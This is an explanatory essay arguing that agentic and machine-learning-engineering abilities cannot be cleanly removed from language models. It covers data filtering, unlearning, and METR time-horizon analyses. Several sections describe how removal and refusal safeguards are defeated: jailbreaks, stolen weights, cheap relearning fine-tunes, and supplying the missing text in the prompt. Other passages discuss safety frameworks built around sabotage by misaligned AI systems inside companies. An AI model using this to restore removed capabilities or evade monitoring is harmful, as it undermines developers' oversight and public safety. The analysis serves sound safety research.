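# Why autonomous agentic and machine learning engineering capabilities are poor removal targets

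## What it means to remove a capability

Capability removal is the attempt to make an AI model unable to do something, by changing the data it learns from or the numbers inside it. Teaching a model to decline leaves the ability in place. Most work on removal has targeted dangerous knowledge, especially about biological and chemical weapons, and developers can keep a good deal of it out of a model with little harm to the model's other abilities. AI companies also treat planning over long tasks, using tools and doing machine learning research as a possible source of serious risk. But customers pay for much the same abilities, and it is far from obvious that developers can remove them without weakening everything else a model can do.

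### Where a model's abilities sit

A large language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, whose values determine what the model can do without outside help. Engineers don't set the weights by hand or label them by what they do. The same weight may take part in computations about chemistry, French grammar and spreadsheet formulas, so nobody can remove an ability from a model the way they would delete a file.

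Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word throughout an enormous body of text, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. In post-training, developers then train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. For a programming task, the grade can simply be whether the finished code passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training. This complicates removal, because an ability that a model acquires through practice may not come from any single body of text that a developer could delete.

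### Removing and restricting

Data filtering removes text on an unwanted subject before pretraining. The developer uses keyword lists, or a small model that detects the subject, to flag text in the training data, then discards the flagged text and trains only on the rest. A gap in the filter may be discovered only after the training run, and fixing it means training again.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had been trained on everything except the text to be forgotten. Hardly anyone can afford to train such a model for comparison, so researchers settle for a looser goal, which is that the model should lose the content of the unwanted text and keep everything else. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text,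 so that each adjustment makes the model less likely to produce it. Qiu and colleagues point out that this often harms general ability, because many of the words in that text have nothing to do with the knowledge being removed. Later methods concentrate on the words that matter, train the model to give harmless substitute answers, or alter the internal activity that the unwanted text produces.

This definition suits documents better than skills. Qiu and colleagues include capabilities among the possible targets of unlearning, and the usual procedure is to assemble texts that represent the target. They consider this significantly harder than making a model forget specific passages, because the method must also handle the links between the target and its neighbours. One can imagine what F would contain for a nerve agent, but it is hard to know which documents would represent the habit of noticing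 that a plan has failed and trying another.

Localisation prepares a model during training for the deletion of a capability. When the model trains on text about a chosen subject, the training procedure directs the updates to a reserved group of weights, which the developer can later set to zero. One training run could then produce two models, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The method works only to the extent that the capability is stored in the reserved weights. If the model also learns it from unlabelled text, the capability will be stored in other weights too.

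Developers more often restrict an ability than remove it. Refusal training teaches a model, during post-training, to turn down certain requests. Classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers and trigger a block or a switch to another model. Restricted access means offering the full system only to some users. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, still has plans from October 2024 on its safety policy web page. They describe classifiers that score an answer as the model produces it, and a tiered system that relaxes the safeguards for partners who pass a check of their trustworthiness and purpose. Qiu and colleagues also use the word "unlearning" for methods that adjust only a model's inputs or outputs. Those methods leave the weights unchanged, so they are restrictions.

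The difference between removing a capability and blocking access to it matters most when someone gets past the block. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats refusal training, gives access to an ability the model had all along. A thief who copies the weights can run them without any classifier and train the refusals away. The developer's own staff may use versions with fewer restrictions than the public product. Successful removal would hold in all of these cases.

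A removal succeeds if it passes three tests. First, the target ability must be gone. Testers have to look for it with rephrased questions, other languages and jailbreaks, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score on a naive test as one that cannot do it. Second, the retained abilities must be intact, including those closest to the target. For example, a model without weapons knowledge should still be able to explain to a nurse how an infection spreads. Third, the target ability must not return easily, whether through brief further training, documents that a user pastes into the prompt, or the model's own reasoning from what it still knows. Passing one test alone is trivial, since scrambling every weight destroys any target and leaving the model untouched preserves every other ability. A target counts as separable if a developer can remove it without measurable loss to the retained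 abilities.

### Agentic capability and machine learning engineering

Agentic capability is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, choosing actions and using tools with little human direction. For example, a model asked to move an online store to a new payment provider has to read the existing code, look up the provider's documentation, edit a dozen files and run a trial purchase. If it then finds that refunds no longer work, it has to trace and repair the fault without breaking anything else.

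Machine learning engineering is the work of building, training, debugging and improving machine learning systems, including the research choices involved. In a typical problem, a speech-recognition model trains well for two days, and then its error rate jumps. The cause could be a corrupted batch of data, updates to the model that are too large, or a failing chip. The engineer picks the most likely explanation, tests it on a short, small-scale run, and decides whether the fix justifies starting over. A model that does this unaided is also exercising agentic capability, so the two targets overlap.

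### Why anyone would want them gone

If AI systems do AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's concern that AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and that people could lose practical control over its development. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

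Companies have written such worries into safety frameworks, which set out levels of capability and the precautions for each. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The most detailed threshold for research automation is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress runs at double the rate expected without significant AI contributions, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally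 triple in a year, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and doubling the rate of progress would raise it to 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic now treats this threshold as met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026 in which the company bases that determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic develops its systems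 around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In the same article, an Anthropic co-founder says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic's policy does not require it to remove the capability from its models once they cross the threshold, and its recommendations for the industry do not include removal either. The policy commits the company to pursue ambitious security research projects, log all critical development activity, and use AI to search those logs for problems. It also commits the company to check systematically how its models behave, improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. Anthropic reported the goal for internal attacks complete in October, in its *Frontier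 Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), and that goal concerned classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. For the industry, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to resist the best-resourced attackers, controls on insiders up to the chief executive, and evidence that models have no dangerous goals. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter about pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place before the next capability level. It now commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors.

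Anthropic's policy has a separate entry for autonomy, under misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for goal-directed operation and subterfuge, so that sabotage with catastrophic consequences becomes plausible. A developer may at first argue that its models are safe because they are not capable enough to carry out such sabotage. Anthropic treats this as a fact to establish by testing and nowhere proposes making it true by removing capabilities.

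OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a category for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, and the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was being rewritten and that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced a Critical designation in cybersecurity for the company's Astra model, which the company has had to act on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had set out the response while that designation was still only a possibility. It included more secure research environments, wider monitoring of the reasoning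 that models write out before they act, and more alignment research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can fully automate the work of a Google research team. It pairs both levels with security for the weights, and proposes automated monitoring for models that might work against their developers.

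These companies have little reason to delete research ability from the models they use themselves. The first goal in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes building an automated AI researcher while keeping people in the loop. Removal would make more sense for models that a company sells or releases, or as a precaution in case a model is stolen. But this would leave part of the danger in place. Anthropic noted in a May 2025 revision that the threats it associates with automated AI research mostly involve sabotage by AI systems inside the company and generally do not depend on stolen weights.

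### The argument in four premises

The case against removing these capabilities runs as follows.

1. Removal is cheap only when the target is separable. Read strictly, this is close to a definition. It becomes a claim about the world once one adds that separability depends on overlap: the more a target shares with ordinary tasks, in training data and in the computations inside the model, the more damage its removal does. An experiment would refute this if it deleted an ability that shares most of its components with ordinary tasks, and performance on those tasks held steady.

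2. Agentic capability and machine learning engineering consist mainly of general competences, meaning abilities that many kinds of task draw on, such as writing code, following instructions or noticing an error. Two models with equal scores in general coding and reasoning would count against this if one of them remained far worse at long tasks or at machine learning research, even after testers had done their best to bring the ability out. So would the discovery of internal machinery that these tasks need and other tasks do not.

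3. What is specific to these capabilities is small, public and easily restored. It would include the names and quirks of software libraries, standard training recipes and the findings of published papers. The premise fails if a model that has lost this material still lags after it gets the manuals, the papers and a modest amount of further training. It also fails if the decisive know-how turns out to be extensive and to exist only inside a few companies.

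4. A cut deep enough to lower the risk therefore also destroys the model's usefulness. The counterexample would be a model that fails at automated research, keeps failing when skilled people try to restore the ability, and does ordinary software and office work about as well as before.

One premise can be false while another is true. If general competences make up most of machine learning engineering but the small remainder is hard to restore, a developer could lower the risk by deleting only the remainder. It is also unclear how much of an ability must be removed, because lowering a risk does not require eliminating the ability entirely. For example, under the replacement test in Anthropic's policy, a model that could do the work of the company's researchers only at ten times their cost would not meet the threshold.

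## Why weapons knowledge can be filtered out

If the first premise is right, removing knowledge should do the least harm to a model's general performance when ordinary tasks rarely use that knowledge. Researchers have closely studied one such case, the biology relevant to weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

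A target is separable when it meets four conditions. First, few documents teach it, so a developer can delete them all and lose little other text. Second, it is precise, so those documents tend to contain distinctive names and terms that a filter can find, and a half-remembered version is of little use. Third, other tasks do not need it, so removing it does not harm other abilities. Fourth, the model cannot rederive it from what it still knows, so the gap remains after filtering. For example, a model that has never read the boiling point of an obscure solvent can at best estimate it, whereas it can work out the product of 317 and 46 by multiplying, even if it has never read the answer.

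### A model trained without dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion were general web text, and the final 50 billion included more instructive and specialist material.

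Their filter has two stages. They first had a larger model extract technical terms from scientific papers on the unwanted subject, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, which picked out the ones to discard. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

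O'Brien and colleagues preferred to discard too much rather than too little. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that contained two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the finishing text. A mixed version used the classifier only in the finishing phase and removed 4.96% of the text there. A third version used the classifier in both phases, discarded only likely matches, and removed 0.94% and 2.02%. The text that teaches the subject is therefore probably a small part of what the strictest filter removed. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers repeated some permitted text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

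The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose harmless questions stand in for dangerous ones. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that hides the options and checks which answer the model rates as most probable.

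| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on each of the first three rows, so the strictly filtered model does no better than chance when the options are hidden. When the options are shown, it keeps more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, though test-taking tricks may account for some of that. A sign of this came when O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by training models on deliberately false biology. Models can't learn correct facts from false text, yet this training often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it familiarised them with the vocabulary.

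The strict filter lowered scores by 1.7 points on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, several of them biological. The mixed filter lowered them by only 0.1 points, and its average across the general tests was higher than with no filter. The researchers conclude that unrelated abilities show no loss, which is fair for the abilities they tested. But the models are small, get more than half of MMLU wrong, and were not trained to follow instructions or act as agents. Short quizzes would also miss damage to knowledge of, say, advanced immunology.

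### How far the damage spreads

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology dropped first.

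Chen and colleagues' work also shows how hard it can be to define dangerous text. Of the classifiers they tried, a large model with written instructions did best on artificial examples. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the score on weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that classifiers learn the idea of harm better from labelled examples than from instructions.

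Filtering whole documents also wastes text, because a long article on farming may contain only one sentence about disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, which is closely related. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the stricter of their two methods, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it.

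This left the largest model able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut, and both methods became more effective as the models grew. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance, and in free answers they produced claims such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

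Text about health is all over the web, but medical knowledge could still be removed because a classifier could recognise it and the other subjects on the tests did not depend on it. So the number of documents on a subject seems to affect how much is lost by removing it more than whether it can be removed. A developer who filters a common subject gives up more text, and Rathi and Radford found that the most aggressive filters lowered performance in all areas.

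Filtering pretraining data also works on protein language models, which are trained on amino-acid sequences instead of prose. Biologists use these models to predict, among other things, how a mutation will change a protein. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average rank correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured mutation effects by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins.

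In the model with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. A filter that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out just 0.11%, but it worsened the prediction of viral sequences nearly two thirds as much. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the finer comparisons between model sizes are less certain than the overall pattern.

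In the two language model experiments that looked closely at neighbouring subjects, performance dropped in those subjects first, as the premise predicts. The results support the claim that removing a capability does little damage to others when it overlaps little with them. Neither experiment tried a target that shares most of its components with ordinary tasks, so they don't show how quickly the damage grows as overlap increases. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or localisation to separate.

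Companies filter their training data too, but publish little about it. In the documentation for its open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing such details for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright.

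### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models on the scientific papers that the filter was meant to exclude. The models substantially resisted relearning it over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers apply after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity whenever an unwanted subject comes up. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

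The resistance is less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs under $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much and that anyone able to run 100 could run more. They expect obtaining the text to be the main difficulty, since the makers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on its tests and datasets, and more dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Viral protein data is easier to obtain because most of the sequences are public. Retraining the largest protein model on them restored its lost performance for between $47 and $79.

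Filtering is still harder to undo than unlearning. Rathi and Radford retrained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with token filtering needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with a leading unlearning method. The unlearned model's prediction error also dropped almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually, as expected if they were learning the subject for the first time.

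An attacker can also give the model the missing text instead of retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions generated from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The practical danger is smaller than it sounds, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. But the failure follows from the method, since filtering is meant to leave general skills intact, including the ability to read a passage and apply it.

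The remaining possibility is that a model could rederive the missing knowledge from permitted material, and the protein experiments provide the best evidence on this. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, so training on the other viruses did little to make up for the missing ones. They also fine-tuned a model that had seen no viral proteins, using only laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. General practice at predicting mutations could therefore make up for part of the missing knowledge, but it did not replace the viral sequences.

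### Facts, propensities and skills

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. In earlier experiments by other groups, models trained on data with less toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of the training documents, but not propensities such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, because a model needs no precise knowledge to show them.

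There is a similar difference in unlearning. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) found that a method for unlearning dangerous knowledge reduced toxic language by only 2–3%, while a method they designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%.

A skill, such as finding a fault in a program, differs from both a fact and a propensity, because nobody can look it up and a model that tends to try it can still fail. O'Brien and colleagues did not test skills, so their conjecture does not settle whether filtering would remove one. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier selects text by the knowledge it contains, whereas an ideal filter would select the text that improves the unwanted ability. The two selections overlap well enough for medicine, but much of the text that matters for a skill might look unrelated to it.

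*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) traced models' answers to the training text that influenced them. Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

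The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to delete it, train the model again and compare. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the outcome with influence functions. For a document x, the estimate is

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its prediction error on the document, and f(θ) is how well it predicts the answer in question. Reading from the right, ∇L gives the direction in which the document pulls the weights during training. The matrix H describes how sharply the overall training error rises as the weights move, and its inverse converts that pull into an estimated shift in the weights. Finally, ∇f converts the shift into a change in the probability of the answer. To check the method, the researchers removed the highest-scoring documents from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and trained again.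 Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents for every question. For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though many intermediate results, like 7 − 4 = 3, appeared elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for reasoning questions contained the procedure. For slopes, they included a textbook exercise and a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, while the influential documents for each factual question were mostly different.

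One of the factual questions was what year the Beinecke Library opened. A filter could find most pages that mention the date and discard them without much loss. But the filter would have to discard mathematics lessons and working code to stop a model from calculating slopes. Text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, was ten times as common among the most influential documents for reasoning as in the training data overall.

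The evidence is indirect, however. The 5 million documents are only a sample, and rare texts outside it could have had a decisive influence on the reasoning answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they did find were so plainly relevant. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning data. For the larger model, influence was somewhat less concentrated for facts than for reasoning, which goes against the simple picture of a fact that sits in a handful of documents. This may be because a model has to see a fact many times before it remembers it. The tasks were also limited to school mathematics. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with equations, so the experiment found procedures that many similar questions share, not a single faculty of reasoning behind them all. Code mattered for every task, though. The experiment did not test whether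 models learn to plan or debug in the same way, although that is plausible.

### Weapons work also takes skill

A biologist might object that the comparison so far is between facts and skills, when biology and machine learning each need both. This objection is largely right. Making a weapon also takes general biology and the ability to find out why an experiment failed, and a filter for dangerous facts removes neither. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, and that real ability in this area may also require interpreting images and using tools as an agent. Their experiments show that a developer can remove part of what a weapons project needs, but a test of factual knowledge cannot show whether the rest would be enough without it.

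The objection makes the contrast between the two fields a matter of degree, so the scores below use the four conditions to compare three examples. The first is a sample question from WMDP-Bio, which asks which mutations appeared consistently when H5N1 influenza spread through the air in a mammal. The second is a laboratory skill, finding out why a cell culture keeps dying. The third is a machine learning skill, finding out why the error rate in a training run has suddenly jumped. The scores are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

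| Condition | The H5N1 mutations | Why a cell culture keeps dying | Why a training run has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes from few documents | Yes: some papers, and the reviews that repeat them | No: protocols, manuals, theses and forums, and some of it nobody writes down | No: papers, textbooks, code and forums |
| It is precise | Yes | Partly: each possible cause is, but choosing among them is not | Partly: the standard remedies are, but choosing among them is not |
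| Other tasks do not need it | Mostly: vaccine research and disease surveillance do | No: much of biomedical research does | No: ordinary software work uses the same method |
| The model cannot rederive it | Mostly: it is the result of an experiment | Partly: general biology suggests causes, but somebody has to inspect the culture | No: the model can run tests and read the results |

The laboratory skill scores much closer to the machine learning skill than to the fact. Developers can therefore filter out some of the biological knowledge needed to make weapons, but probably not the laboratory skill, and so not the whole ability to make them. Removing that knowledge may still lower the risk considerably, because a project can stall when it lacks one fact that nobody involved knows how to find.

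A machine learning project is less likely to stall in this way, because the two skills differ most in the last row. A cell culture can take days to show whether a change has helped, and a person usually has to make the change and check the dish. A model with access to a computer can change the settings of a small training run by itself, restart it and see within minutes whether the error rate still jumps.

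## Long-horizon planning as reliability over many steps

A model that repairs a failing training run takes many small steps, most of them ordinary, such as reading a log, changing a number or restarting a program. Long projects might require only doing such steps reliably, or they might also depend on a separate planning faculty that keeps track of the goal and gets the work back on course after a mistake. If that faculty exists, a developer could in principle damage it without affecting short tasks. If it doesn't, the only way to make a model worse at long tasks is to make its steps less reliable, which would also make it worse at short tasks because they consist of the same steps.

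### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's measure of long-task ability. They timed people with relevant expertise on 170 tasks, mostly in software, with some in cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. AI agents attempted the same tasks, usually several times each. METR plots an agent's success rate against the logarithm of the time people needed and fits a logistic curve. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3 model, it was about 110 minutes of human work, though the agent itself may take far less time or far more.

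Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues think the main causes were greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use. All of these also help with tasks that take a few minutes, and planning is not among them.

### A half-life for AI agents

Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and that one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. If every step takes a person equally long, n grows in proportion to the length of the task, t, so each added minute multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. Let H be the length at which that chance is one half. A task of length 2H contains two such stretches and succeeds a quarter of the time, and a task of length 3H an eighth. In general,

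success(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model by analogy with radioactive decay. He judged that it fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two days' work by continuing in the same way. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days'.

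If a removal cut a model's horizon from 240 minutes to 24, success on ten-minute tasks would fall from 2^(−10/240), or 97%, to 2^(−10/24), or 75%. Success on one-hour tasks would fall from 84% to 18%. A developer targeting projects of several hours would also make the model fail a quarter of ten-minute tasks, up from about one in 35.

### Testing the half-life

The model predicts 80% success on tasks ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on METR's original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. If a task of 4 hours 49 minutes were a chain of independent 27-minute tasks, 80% success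 on each would give about 9% success on the whole rather than 50%.

Success on real work also falls more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under the half-life model, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks should have been about 21%, but OpenAI's estimate was 35%. In March, the estimates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where the model predicts 5%.

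Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and the best fit for every model was a falling rate. His original formula was therefore too optimistic about tasks shorter than the horizon and too pessimistic about longer ones.

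The example needs redoing with a curve that fits better. METR's logistic curve is

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β sets how steeply success declines. METR reads both horizons off such a curve, so the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are enough to recover the slope. At 27 minutes, success is 80% only if (27/289)^β = 1/4, which gives β ≈ 0.58. The table keeps that slope and again cuts the horizon from 240 minutes to 24.

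| Length of task | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 97% → 75% | 87% → 63% |
| 1 hour | 84% → 18% | 69% → 37% |
| 4 hours | 50% → 0.1% | 50% → 21% |

The loss on ten-minute tasks is about as large as before, but the loss on four-hour tasks is much smaller. On the logistic curve, a tenfold cut in the horizon divides the odds of success by 10^0.58, or about 3.8, at every task length. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* interprets this pattern by comparing a task's length to a chess player's rating, so a longer task is like a stronger opponent rather than a longer series of games. On that reading, a removal lowers the model's own rating, which reduces its odds of success on tasks of every length.

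This makes selective removal harder than the half-life model predicts. If a developer cut success on four-hour tasks from 50% to 5%, success on ten-minute tasks would be 88% under the half-life model but 25% on the logistic curve.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. METR had so few suitable tasks for Claude Opus 4.5 that the upper limit of its time-horizon estimate exceeded 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A 24-minute horizon falls in that range, so a small change in ability can move it a long way.

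### Whether length itself causes failure

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate fall with task length, even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. Each kind has a constant failure rate. Overall success is 47% for one-hour tasks and 44% for two-hour tasks. The drop is small because the agent already fails almost all the hard tasks at one hour.

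*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a logistic horizon curve can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precisely METR measures the curve. Repeated attempts at the same task can provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as likely as passing a two-hour task once. The equivalent single task is longer than two hours if the failure rate falls during the task, and shorter if it rises.

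In the main analyses, Zhao found no model whose matching length was reliably more than double. The matching length was reliably less than double for the five most capable models on METR's original tasks, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times. The same was true for three of the five models that allowed this comparison on METR's newer tasks. But when Zhao used all pairs of attempts and kept only the tasks whose length came from timing people, the matching length was not reliably less than double for any of the ten leading models.

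There is thus no good evidence that agents get safer as a task goes on, and there is some evidence that they get less safe. The conclusion that they get less safe assumes that a two-hour task is a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data cannot test this assumption because it doesn't include any task at two lengths. Long tasks may instead be harder for AI than the extra human time implies. Zhao proposes testing this by stopping the same task at several points and running each version repeatedly.

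Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had already varied length directly, using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number. At every turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The prompt supplies both the plan and the knowledge, so any errors come from execution.

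If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, its 50% horizon, the task length it completes half the time, is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain too small to notice on a short test can therefore multiply the length of the tasks a model can finish. In the experiments, larger models kept a running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

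A developer could also use this arithmetic to limit a model's horizon. Lowering per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99% shortens the horizon tenfold, but a ten-step job still succeeds 90% of the time. This is the strongest argument for removal under the half-life model, and it holds as long as ordinary requests need few steps. For a 69-step job, the same change lowers the success rate from 93% to 50%.

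In the experiments, however, accuracy fell as the number of turns grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at a late turn. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and the length of the text alone did not explain this. Language models learn to continue text in the way it began, so earlier wrong sums may make another more likely. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected.

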